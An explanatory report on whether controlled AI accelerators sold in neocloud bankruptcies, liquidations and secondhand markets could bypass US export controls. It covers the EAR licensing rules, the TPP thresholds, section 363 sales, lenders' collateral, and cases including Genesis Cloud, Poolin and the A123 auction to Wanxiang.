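# Bankruptcy sales and used GPUs as routes around AI chip export controls

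## Which chips are controlled and how a failed company's hardware is sold

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) to China and dozens of other countries. A manufacturer selling these chips new can take time to vet a customer, but a bankrupt company's chips are often sold quickly and in bulk, by people who have a duty to raise money for creditors. Export law and insolvency law each partly determine who may buy the chips and who checks where they go, and the officials who administer one rarely deal with the other.

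The controlled chips are accelerators, which are processors that carry out thousands of multiplications in parallel. These multiplications are most of the work of training or running an AI model. The best-known accelerators are the American company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), including the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022) and the more recent B300. A server commonly holds eight of these GPUs.

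A neocloud is a young company whose main business is renting out accelerators, often bought with borrowed money. *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* (The Information, October 2026) reported that investors were worried about how much debt these companies had. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as predicting "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 of them. Musk is a competitor, since his company SpaceX also borrows heavily to buy GPUs.

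### The export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS first put advanced AI chips under special controls in October 2022, citing China's military modernization and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state draws on civilian industry and research for its armed forces (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). A year later, BIS added that AI models trained on these chips can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). By that reasoning, selling to a civilian buyer in China does little to reduce the risk. Selling used chips doesn't either,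 because a working secondhand accelerator can do the same calculations as a new one.

The EAR require a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before a controlled chip goes to certain places or companies. The places include China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, which the EAR list as Country Group D:5, along with two further groups of countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country also needs a license wherever it takes delivery outside the United States, so a Chinese group cannot avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Europe.

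How much a license requirement restricts exports depends on how readily the agency grants licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review license applications for chip exports to China with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones, subject to conditions.

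Suppose a failed company in Texas leaves behind a server full of H100s, and a broker in Ohio buys it. This is not an export, because *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), expressly excludes movements between parts of the United States. If the broker then ships the server to Malaysia, that is an export, which BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines as an actual shipment out of the United States "in any manner". If the Malaysian buyer sells the server to another company in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer, even if the server does not move. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. If the new owner sends the server on to China, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. But if the server only passes through Malaysia on its way to China, BIS treats the original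 shipment as an export to China.

Export controls continue to apply to a server through any resale, foreclosure or bankruptcy. The Bureau of Industry and Security claims jurisdiction over everything physically in the United States, over all US-origin goods "wherever located", and over certain foreign goods made with US technology or software. The third category matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and many go straight to Asian customers without entering the United States. *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concludes that the controls apply to a GPU "in perpetuity".

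If a chip needed no license when it was first exported but BIS later requires one, the new requirement applies to the next reexport or transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that part of the November 2026 rule binds whoever holds the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. A liquidator who takes over a bankrupt company's data center may therefore face restrictions that did not exist when the company installed the chips.

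Whoever ships the goods out of the United States, or onward from a third country, is responsible for obtaining any required license. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, most violations are subject to strict liability, so an exporter can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know it was breaking the rules. The firm puts the maximum at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a sale of thousands of H100s, twice the transaction value is much more than $370,000. Criminal cases can bring up to 20 years in prison, though prosecutors generally reserve them for deliberate evasion.

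Other people in the chain violate the export rules if they go ahead with a transaction knowing that someone has broken those rules over the goods or is about to. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from warning signs that a seller ignored. So the liquidator in Texas needs no license to sell to the broker in Ohio, but may not close the deal if it knows that the broker will probably ship to China without one.

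The EAR do not require any official to review a sale inside the United States. Even a US subsidiary of a Chinese company could buy accelerators in Texas and run them there without receiving an export under these definitions, although a separate national-security review of foreign investment might apply. Licensing first becomes an issue when someone prepares to ship the machines abroad, and by then they may have had several owners.

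### How BIS measures a chip

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered entries. The entry for advanced chips is Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, and a companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain them. A chip falls under 3A090 mainly because of its total processing performance (TPP), a score that the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in 2023 as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

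MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each step as two operations. A manufacturer's published speed already includes that doubling, so in practice the calculation is the data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the numbers the chip is multiplying.

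The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

That puts the A100 4 percent over the line. The H100, in its fastest common version, runs at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

This is more than three times the threshold. Because speed is multiplied by bit length, a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting it at a different precision. The A100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, at 624 trillion operations per second, but 624 × 8 is again 4,992. If the results differ between precisions, BIS uses the highest.

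Sellers and buyers can still miscalculate the TPP. Nvidia's literature often gives a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS counts only the ordinary "dense" speed. Using the sparse figure for the H100 gives a score of nearly 32,000. The same paragraph of the entry also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a designer could split one large processor into several small ones that each scored below 4,800.

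The definition uses a chip's theoretical performance, which BIS calculates from the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. Age and wear therefore don't change a used chip's classification. An A100 that has run hot for five years, or that its owner has throttled to save power, scores 4,992, the same as a new one. A liquidator can look up the classification from the model number.

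### How hardware leaves a failing company

A neocloud's trouble usually starts with its loans. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a $2.6 billion loan to CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, that covers 70 percent of the cost of the GPUs. Comparable equipment loans run for four and a half to 4.75 years. Feeley argues that the chips lose value faster than borrowers pay down such loans, and cites a 57 percent fall in an index of H100 rental prices between late 2023 and October 2025. Rental prices are only a rough guide to resale prices, but if the two move together, selling the chips may not repay the loan. For example, a company that bought $100 million of accelerators with a $70 million loan, and repaid the principal evenly over 4.75 years, would still owe about $40.5 million after two years. If all the accelerators then sold for $35 million,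 the lender would be $5.5 million short.

A borrower defaults when it misses a payment or breaks another term of the loan. Default does not always lead to a sale. The lender can extend the loan, and Nvidia has its own reasons to keep its customers in business. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for the industry and asks how much further its support will go.

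If the lender loses patience, it can turn to its collateral. A secured lender has a claim on particular property, here the servers, and in the United States it may generally take possession after a default without going to court, provided it does so peacefully. It must then dispose of the property in a commercially reasonable way. Some contracts let lenders rent the hardware out instead. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion debt facility for Musk's AI company xAI, under which the lenders may take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out until they are repaid. McNulty doubts that lenders would want to. Data-center GPUs fail at a rate of roughly 9 percent a year, and the value of a cluster depends on engineers who may leave when the company fails. Because such a lender wants repayment and has little interest in owning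 computers, an early sale is attractive.

A bankruptcy filing stops creditors from seizing a company's assets unless the court allows it. In a Chapter 11 case, the usual form for a company that hopes to survive or to sell itself whole, the existing managers normally stay in charge and hire an investment bank to find a buyer. The bank typically earns a fee that depends on closing a deal. The court must approve a sale of the business under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, and it can refuse the highest bid. An expert interviewed for *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp 2026) expects this sort of outcome for neoclouds, with the assets staying where they are under new control and probably at a new price. Feeley gives a reason to agree, saying that the scarce part of a failed neocloud is its site with a working power connection, which is worth most with machines running in it. When a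 business is sold this way, the chips may not move, and the export question then depends on who the new owner is and whom it rents to.

In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee takes over from the managers, sells the company's property and distributes the proceeds to creditors, which scatters the hardware. Federal law caps the trustee's commission on a sliding scale that falls to 3 percent of whatever the trustee pays out above $1 million. If the debt on the servers exceeds their value, the trustee may give them up to the lender, who then sells them without a judge's oversight.

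Either way, the seller will probably hire specialists. An auctioneer divides the equipment into lots and takes a percentage of the price. A broker finds a buyer privately for a commission, or buys the servers outright to resell at a higher price. IT asset disposition firms remove a business's unwanted computers, erase the drives, test the parts and resell what still works, for a fee or a share of the proceeds. These sales are part of the secondary market, which includes every sale of a chip or server after the first sale to a user.

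None of the people handling the sale earns more by finding out where a server will be a year later. The trustee owes a duty to the creditors, and the auctioneer's commission rises with the bid. They still have reason to be careful, because they can be liable under the EAR and some customers are cautious. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises data centers to trace a GPU's chain of custody and check its export licenses before buying, because an earlier violation can "taint" the chip for later owners. A seller with good records may therefore get a better price from a lawful buyer, but a buyer who intends to break the rules doesn't need the records and can still make the highest offer.

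US courts have little role in the sale when a company fails abroad. If a company fails in Malaysia, for instance, a locally appointed liquidator, who also works for creditors, handles its assets under Malaysian law. If the company also has property in the United States, the liquidator can ask a US bankruptcy court for recognition and help under Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, but the Malaysian proceeding governs the servers in Malaysia. The EAR still apply to those servers. Under the November 2026 rule, selling a rack of H100s to another firm in the same city can require a US license, which the same sale between two firms in Texas would not, though the liquidator may see it as an ordinary domestic sale.

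## Failed computing companies and where their machines went

No public case appears to exist of a controlled chip going from a bankruptcy or liquidation to China or any other restricted country. No neocloud appears to have sold controlled GPUs in an insolvency during 2026, either. But few neoclouds have failed so far, and one that did, Genesis Cloud, left no public account of what happened to its servers, so a diverted chip could easily have gone unnoticed. Bankrupt bitcoin-mining companies left better records. Like neoclouds, they filled large buildings with expensive hardware that aged quickly, though their machines are not controlled accelerators.

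### Genesis Cloud

Genesis Cloud, a small Munich company founded in 2018, rented out GPUs by the hour. Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud* lists 24 employees and $6.6 million in funding. In 2021 the company was renting out Nvidia gaming cards, which score well under the 4,800 threshold. It later opened a second site in Norway, and in November 2023 it began offering H100s. Its failure therefore did involve controlled accelerators, though it isn't clear whether Genesis Cloud owned or leased them.

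Genesis Cloud had been under price pressure for some time, and by March 2023 it had cut the hourly rate for one gaming card, the RTX 3090, from $1.70 to $0.70. The public evidence of its closure is a Reddit post and the suffix "i.L." ("in liquidation") after the company's name on its website. German companies also use that suffix when they wind up voluntarily, so it does not prove that Genesis Cloud was insolvent.

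Bizety does not give the buyer, the price or the number of H100s in the servers. The number was probably small. At the $25,000 to $30,000 per card that Bizety cites, all the money the company ever raised would have bought 220 to 264 H100s, with nothing left for servers, although it could have obtained more through loans or leases. If the buyer was another German company with no Chinese parent, the sale would ordinarily have needed no US license. Neither such a sale nor an unlawful one would appear in US licensing records, so those records cannot show which took place.

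### Compute North and Poolin

Bitcoin miners compete to process transactions in return for new bitcoin. The chips in their machines can calculate one cryptographic function and very little else, so they are useless for AI. The cases of Compute North and Poolin are therefore only comparisons.

Compute North, of Minnesota, began as a mining business in 2017 and later turned to hosting, providing space and power for other miners' machines. It filed for Chapter 11 in September 2022 with roughly 200 creditors and estimated its assets at $100 million to $500 million. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Bankrupt Compute North Sells $1.55M in Assets to Flared-Gas Bitcoin Miner* (2026) describes a later sale in which Crusoe Energy, a Colorado company, bought Compute North's containers for just under $1.55 million. Such containers house mining machines and can be moved by truck.

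This was a small piecemeal sale, worth at most about 1.5 percent of the estimated assets. The buyer, Crusoe, was another American computing company, which ran its machines on gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off. It has since become a developer of AI data centers, with about a gigawatt in operation, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026).

Compute North, a hosting company, could not have sold its customers' machines because it did not own them. A neocloud's customers usually own only their data, so if a neocloud fails, many more of the machines are available to creditors.

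Poolin's case is more recent and much better documented. Three former employees of the Chinese bitcoin company BTC.com founded Poolin in China in 2017. By 2019 it ran the world's largest mining pool, a service through which small miners combine their computing power and share the rewards. China banned bitcoin mining in 2021. One founder, Zhibiao "Kevin" Pan, moved to the United States and set up two Delaware companies to mine bitcoin and host other people's machines at two sites in West Texas, Tarbush and Pyote.

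The sites never got the power Pan had planned for. Bondoro's *Case Summary* says that early talks with the utility pointed to more than 600 megawatts, but the initial allocation was only 100. The companies had already ordered machines for the larger figure. They sold the surplus at a discount, and their unaudited books show losses of about $8.8 million on equipment sales between the 2023 and 2025 financial years. The summary doesn't name the buyers.

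Mining and hosting stopped on July 10, 2026, and Poolin's Singapore parent and the two Delaware companies filed for Chapter 11 twelve days later. They reported about $173.1 million in debt, most of it owed to customers whose cryptocurrency Poolin had frozen in 2022. By the time they filed, they had begun disconnecting the machines of a hosting customer, Elektron Energy, and removing them from the sites.

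The court case was mostly about land and electricity. Poolin's advisers contacted more than 335 potential buyers, and seven sent letters of intent, according to The Block's *Former bitcoin miner Poolin files Chapter 11, sets $52 million floor bid* (2026). Thor CALAP made the $52 million floor bid, but affiliates of Hut 8, a bitcoin-mining and data-center company, outbid it at the auction. On October 2 the court approved their offer of $100 million in cash, $74 million of it for Tarbush and $26 million for Pyote, plus up to $80 million later. The Tarbush sale is due to close on December 15, 2026.

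Bondoro's *Poolin Technology PTE. Ltd* lists rights to electricity, a substation, transformers, cooling systems, some land and containers for mining machines among the assets Hut 8 bought, but no mining machines. The later payment of up to $80 million depends on Hut 8 leasing out data-center capacity that uses the sites' power, or selling the property to someone who will build a data center. Bitcoin mining does not count. Hut 8 therefore bought the sites, with their infrastructure in place, for their possible use in AI. The machines that had been there went elsewhere, some of them years before any court was involved.

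In a third mining case, even more people had a claim to the machines. NFN8 Group owed money to more than 250 equipment lessors when it filed for Chapter 11 in Texas in February 2026 after a fire, according to Chapter 11 Cases' *Bitcoin Mining Company NFN8 Group Files Chapter 11 After Fire*. A lessor can generally reclaim its property if the bankrupt company stops paying for it. If a neocloud had leased its GPUs from hundreds of investors in this way, each could end up looking for a buyer separately.

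### A large GPU cloud that found a buyer

Northern Data, a German company, shows how a struggling GPU cloud can avoid liquidation. It had 22,000 H100s and H200s, far more than Genesis Cloud could have afforded. In October 2025 it withdrew its annual forecast while it considered selling or combining businesses, and Reuters (2025) reported that customers had taken a little over 15,000 of the GPUs, leaving almost a third without a customer. According to BTW Media's *Who can stop the job*, utilization and revenue from the company's largest customer worsened during 2025.

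The company was then acquired, and its services are now called Quake AI. Subsidiaries in several countries operate the hardware, according to BTW Media, which reports no breakup of the fleet. Northern Data was not insolvent, so its case is only partial evidence of what a trustee would do. Still, it is the closest example of controlled accelerators changing hands on this scale because their owner was in difficulty.

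Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that a data center landlord removed the computing company Megaspeed amid suspicions that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. This was not a bankruptcy either, and the suspicions concern chips that Megaspeed obtained while it was still in business.

### What a lender can take

In most neocloud failures, the lenders would have the first claim on the chips. CoreWeave's loans show fairly well what such lenders hold, because the company has to file its main contracts with US securities regulators.

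The neocloud usually creates a subsidiary to borrow the money and own the servers, so that lenders have a claim on one set of machines without competing against the parent's other creditors. CoreWeave's *Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2023) further protects the lenders on one such loan. The parent guarantees the debt and pledges collateral to U.S. Bank Trust Company, which acts for all the lenders. A parent's pledge usually covers its shares in the borrowing subsidiary, which would let lenders take over the subsidiary without disconnecting its servers.

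The collateral also includes customer contracts. A later CoreWeave loan agreement, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, refers to a March 2025 contract with OpenAI that CoreWeave had assigned to the borrowing subsidiary, and to the Dell GPU servers that would be used to fulfill it. The lenders therefore have a claim on both the contract's revenue and the servers. Selling the servers separately would destroy the contract's value.

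The interest rate on a GPU-backed loan depends heavily on the customer's creditworthiness. In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against hardware and a single customer contract. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised on the deal, calls it the first GPU-backed loan with an investment-grade rating. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) says the customer was Meta and the contracts were worth at least $19 billion. Feeley gives the interest rate as 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for secured overnight dollar loans.

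CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 had weaker customers behind it and cost 5.5 points over SOFR. The extra 3.25 points will cost CoreWeave about $84.5 million a year once it has drawn the full loan. The debt lasts until September 2031, but the customer contracts average about three years, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). CoreWeave presented this as a sign of lenders' confidence, and said it may renew the first contracts when they end or lease the capacity to other customers. It will have to do one or the other for roughly the last two years of the loan, at the market price for GPUs at that time.

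The xAI loan that lets lenders rent out the Memphis cluster works similarly. Morgan Stanley arranged it in June 2025, and according to McNulty it carried interest of up to 12.5 percent. For a second cluster, xAI's backers set up a separate company with about $7.5 billion of equity and $12.5 billion of debt. That company buys the GPUs and leases them to xAI for five years. The debt is secured by the chips, and the lenders have no general claim on xAI's other property.

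Renting out a seized cluster can bring in more money than selling it. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, put the price of a new H100 at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026 and found rental rates starting at about $2.20 an hour. Suppose a lender in a hurry could sell a used H100 for $12,500, half the lowest price of a new one. Rented at $2.20 an hour for 80 percent of the year, the same chip would bring in about $15,400. If power, space and staff took half of that, the lender would match the sale price in about 20 months and still own the chip. But if rental prices halved and the costs stayed the same, the rent would only cover the costs, and the lender would have done better to sell.

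A lender also has to know what it is selling. McNulty points out that aircraft have certified appraisers, an international registry and standard maintenance logs, while lenders to GPU companies have little more than an index of rental prices. A damaged GPU can keep producing wrong answers without crashing, so a buyer of used chips with no history will either test them at length or offer less. A working cluster with its engineers still in place sells at a smaller discount.

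However, the lender would need someone to run the cluster. At McNulty's failure rate, about 50 GPUs would fail every day in a cluster of 200,000. The lender would also need the building. In Haynes Boone's *Moerdler in Bisnow*, the data-center lawyer Jeffrey Moerdler describes neoclouds that sign 15-year leases for their sites and rent out computing for three years at most. If a neocloud is a tenant, its landlord may prefer to replace it with one that has newer machines. The lender would then have to find another site with power quickly or sell the GPUs.

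### How strained neoclouds were in late 2026

Lenders became much more cautious in autumn 2026. AI-related companies worldwide issued $23 billion of debt in September, down from $113 billion in June, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). In October the yield on CoreWeave's debt rose above 15 percent. Its shares fell 15.5 percent, then recovered when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company.

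Some of the smaller companies had less financial slack. Second Order by TKN reports that ChronoScale's costs for the quarter to August 31 were $45.6 million, more than the $41.5 million it billed. It also reports that Nebius took a 364-day, $3.5 billion loan from Citi that becomes more expensive every 90 days. A company can manage a loan like that if it can replace it with a longer one. If investors aren't buying new bonds when the loan falls due, even a growing business may not be able to repay it.

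The neoclouds' rising revenue is a reason to doubt that they will fail. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that revenue more than doubled at both CoreWeave and Nebius, and that the AI company Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that its signed orders were more than enough to carry its debts. Huang said CoreWeave needed no financial backstop, according to *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* (Ma, 2026), but he was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia supplies CoreWeave and owns shares in it.

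Signed orders help only if the customers keep paying and the neocloud can afford to build what it has promised. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026). Schmedders argues that cuts to planned spending by a few large customers could hurt many lenders at once, even if nobody defaulted. Nvidia has reduced that risk for CoreWeave by agreeing to buy its unsold computing capacity until 2032. Most other neoclouds are less important to Nvidia and may not get the same help.

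The research firm Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, a figure that includes mergers and friendly takeovers as well as bankruptcies. Analysts at GlobalData, whom Gibson cites, likewise expect companies without strong backing to merge or find a buyer.

### Whether the chips would stay in place

Clusters may stay intact because computing power is scarce and sites with electricity are scarcer. One expert Kulp interviewed warns neocloud customers that they may struggle to find capacity elsewhere, which suggests that a failed neocloud's machines would have eager users.

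Feeley notes that power projects completed in the United States in 2025 typically took 61 months from applying for a grid connection to starting operation, and concludes that a buyer without power is about five years from earning anything. The figure is for projects that supply electricity, so it is a rough guide at best to how long a data center must wait to receive it. But Poolin's auction supports the general point that sites with power are valuable, since bidders nearly doubled the floor price for two sites in West Texas whose mining business had lost money since it began.

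Feeley also compares neoclouds with Global Crossing, a telecoms company that said it had spent more than $15 billion on its fiber-optic network. After its bankruptcy, a Singapore state-linked company bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million in 2003, and the cables kept carrying traffic for years. The comparison is weaker for GPUs because undersea cables aren't dug up for resale, while two people can take a server out of a rack in an afternoon.

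A buyer can want the site and still get rid of the chips. Feeley himself expects a surplus of chips and a continued shortage of power. An owner with a fixed supply of electricity earns more by using processors that do more work per watt. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 does about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as an A100. A new owner might therefore remove the A100s first, all of which are still subject to export controls.

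The chips would also be worth too much to leave behind. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so a megawatt can run about 700 of them. Even at $5,000 each, a fifth of the lowest new price, those 700 would be worth $3.5 million. Hut 8 is paying at most about $760,000 per megawatt for Tarbush, though it still has to build the data center. Power may well be harder to replace than chips, but lenders to an AI company would have a strong reason to recover money from both.

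What happens to the machines depends largely on why the neoclouds fail. Feeley thinks they will have plenty of customers but will fail because they cannot refinance their loans. If he is right, a better-funded company can take over the debts and keep the machines running, as seems to have happened with Northern Data's fleet. If demand for computing falls instead, rental prices will fall too, and lenders will find it harder to justify paying for power and engineers. Many companies would then be selling at the same time, and the buyers who might have kept the clusters together would have spare capacity of their own. The argument from scarcity is therefore least reliable in this kind of downturn, which would also put the most chips on the market.

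Large clusters of recent chips will probably stay where they are in most failures. Older chips, and chips owned by small companies in rented space, are more likely to end up with brokers. Genesis Cloud was a small company, and its H100s are the ones that nobody has publicly accounted for.

The risk also depends on where the servers are. Firmus, a neocloud that gave up a planned stock-market listing in October 2026, rents out Nvidia chips from Melbourne and Singapore and is preparing sites in Malaysia and on the Indonesian island of Batam. According to Second Order by TKN, it owed up to $550 million in advance payments for the Batam chips by December. Firmus has not failed, but if a similar company did, a local liquidator could be selling thousands of accelerators in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. BIS extended the license requirement to all three countries in November.

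## The A123 Systems auction and the law of bankruptcy sales

A Chinese company has bought sensitive American technology at a US bankruptcy auction before. In 2012 Wanxiang, a maker of car parts, won the auction for most of A123 Systems, a Massachusetts company that made lithium-ion batteries for electric cars, power grids and the US military. The comparison with accelerators is loose, because the export rules treated most of A123's batteries much more lightly. The case is still useful because the sale contracts are public and a trustee selling a neocloud's servers would work under the same bankruptcy law.

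### How Wanxiang won the auction

The US Department of Energy had given A123 nearly $250 million in assistance, according to *The Dog that Didn’t Bark* (2013), a memo on the case by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. In August 2012 Wanxiang tried to buy control of the company. Gardner Web's *Wanxiang Group Wins Auction for Battery Maker A123* puts the offer at up to $465 million for an 80 percent stake and says it collapsed, reportedly because the US government opposed it. A123 filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 16, according to its *Asset Purchase Agreement* (2012) with Navitas Systems, the Illinois company that bought its military business.

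Johnson Controls, a Milwaukee car-parts maker, opened the bidding with $125 million for A123's automotive battery unit. At the auction on December 8, Wanxiang beat a joint bid from Johnson Controls and the Japanese company NEC by offering $256.6 million in cash. Judge Kevin Carey approved the sale on December 11. AP reported that A123's lawyers told the judge Wanxiang's bid was more than double Johnson Controls' first offer. That offer, however, had not covered the power-grid and other commercial businesses that Wanxiang was also buying. Navitas paid $2.25 million for the military business, less than 1 percent of the combined price.

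The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) still had to review Wanxiang's purchase. CFIUS is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury Department, that looks for national-security risks in foreign takeovers of US businesses. According to the Boston Globe (2013), Wanxiang said it heard on January 28, 2013 that the committee had cleared the deal, and it completed the purchase the next day. *Skadden Represents A123 Before CFIUS* (Stone, 2013) dates the approval itself to January 29. AP (2013) reported that a Treasury spokeswoman declined to confirm the decision, so the date comes from the companies and their lawyers.

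Wanxiang received A123's civilian technology and customer contracts, its facilities in three states and its factories in China, according to A123 Systems (2013), by then the name of a Wanxiang subsidiary. Wanxiang paid a little over half the maximum it had been willing to spend in August, and did not take on most of A123's debts. The old company had to give up its name and finished its bankruptcy as B456 Systems. Its unsecured creditors were expected to recover about 65 cents on the dollar, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's notice *Battery Maker B456 Systems Bankruptcy Plan Approved*.

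### What Wanxiang could not buy

A123's chief executive, Dave Vieau, said the company had structured the sale "to address potential national security concerns", according to Shepardson's *Chinese Firm Wins Auction for Battery Maker A123*. A123 Systems' *Asset Purchase Agreement* (2012) with Wanxiang excludes from the sale everything covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting weapons and military technology. It also excludes the intellectual property A123 had developed exclusively under its government contracts, and most of the equipment at its research site in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Wanxiang promised not to hire anyone from A123's two government teams for five years.

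A123 stated in the contract that everything else, except for items listed in a schedule, was either "EAR99" (the category for goods that the EAR cover but do not list individually) or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Such goods can usually go to China without a license. A neocloud could not make the same statement about an H100 server.

The separation was less complete for patents. Wanxiang bought the patents and know-how A123 had used in both civilian and military work, then licensed them back to the military business for three years. The license did not cover anything Wanxiang developed later. If the military business could not find engineering or manufacturing help elsewhere, Wanxiang had to supply it for up to two years, on terms agreed with CFIUS. Critics in Congress had asked whether Navitas could make military-grade batteries without Wanxiang's help, and these clauses suggest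 the question was fair.

Some senators also raised export law during the review, pointing out in a letter quoted by the news service PaRR (2013) that US export laws covered A123's products and that ITAR covered its research. The exclusions addressed the point about ITAR. The point about its products was weaker, because the EAR apply to most American commercial goods and require no license for many of them.

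The contract divided the risk that CFIUS would refuse or take too long. Wanxiang placed $25 million in a separate escrow account, on top of an ordinary deposit of $13.3 million, and A123 could keep the money if it ended the deal on certain grounds. If CFIUS had not approved the purchase by January 15, Wanxiang had to name American trustees to hold the company buying the assets. A123 could then have collected the price for its creditors before the review was over. CFIUS approved the purchase 13 days after that deadline, and the sale closed only afterward.

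Cleary Gottlieb calls the clearance strong evidence that CFIUS is not a purely political barrier, since it came despite objections from dozens of lawmakers. The firm could not tell whether the companies had removed the military business on their own initiative or after a hint from the government. But one approval is weak support for a general claim, especially if official opposition had ended Wanxiang's first offer. The parties could also offer a concession by separating a small military business from a large civilian one. A neocloud has much less to concede, since the controlled chips account for most of its servers' value.

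### The duty to get the best price

A bankruptcy trustee has a duty to maximize the value of the estate, the property used to pay creditors. Managers who stay in charge during a Chapter 11 case have the same duty. Vieau was describing this duty when he said that the winning bids would "maximize the value of A123's assets".

The best bid is not always the highest, because a seller also has to consider whether the sale will close. Suppose a US data center company offers $30 million for a failed neocloud's servers, and a foreign company offers $35 million but needs an export license. If the license has an even chance, and a refusal would leave the trustee to sell the servers later for $22 million, the foreign bid is worth $28.5 million on average:

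0.5 × $35 million + 0.5 × $22 million = $28.5 million

The trustee should take the $30 million. But suppose a US broker then offers $33 million and secretly plans to send the servers to China. The broker doesn't ask for a license and can pay within a week, so the trustee should prefer this offer unless something about it looks suspicious. The duty to creditors therefore disadvantages buyers who admit that they need permission, without protecting against a buyer who conceals it.

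### What section 363 does

A trustee can sell only what the estate owns. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, stresses that bankruptcy does not enlarge a company's property rights, and warns that some AI companies may find they have little to sell. The paper mainly covers software, models and data, but the same rule applies to hardware. If a neocloud leases its GPUs, the trustee can sell whatever rights the company has under the lease, but not the chips themselves.

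Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, a company that regularly sells its old servers may be able to keep doing so in bankruptcy without asking the judge. For a sale outside the ordinary course of business, the trustee must notify creditors, normally at least 21 days ahead, and the court holds a hearing if anyone objects. The judge mainly asks whether the sale has a sound business reason and whether the process was fair. Section 363 shortens the waiting period for federal antitrust notifications, but it has no similar provision for CFIUS or export licenses and does not require the trustee to tell BIS about a sale.

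The court can let the buyer take the property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. The trustee must meet one of five conditions, such as showing that the lender whose claim would be removed consents, or that the price is higher than the value of all the liens on the property. The lender's claim usually moves to the proceeds of the sale. A buyer of 1,000 used H100s therefore doesn't have to worry that the failed company's bank will seize them.

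Section 363 also protects a buyer who acts in good faith. If a creditor appeals the sale and wins, the sale still stands unless a court had put it on hold during the appeal. Good faith means roughly that the buyer paid fair value and did not collude with other bidders or commit fraud. A judge can find good faith without asking where the goods will go next.

A123 Systems and Wanxiang agreed on a non-exhaustive list of 18 things that the sale order should do. The order was to give Wanxiang clear title, find that it had bought in good faith and take effect immediately, without the usual 14-day pause. None of the 18 concerned export controls.

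### Why export law survives the sale

A bankruptcy judge cannot remove an export license requirement under section 363, because it is not the kind of property interest that section covers. A lien gives a lender a right to the server, whereas the EAR restrict what any owner may do with it. Someone who buys a house free of mortgages still has to follow the zoning rules, and a buyer with a valid sale order still needs a license to ship an H100 to China. The good-faith rule doesn't change this, because it protects the buyer's ownership, not the ability to export.

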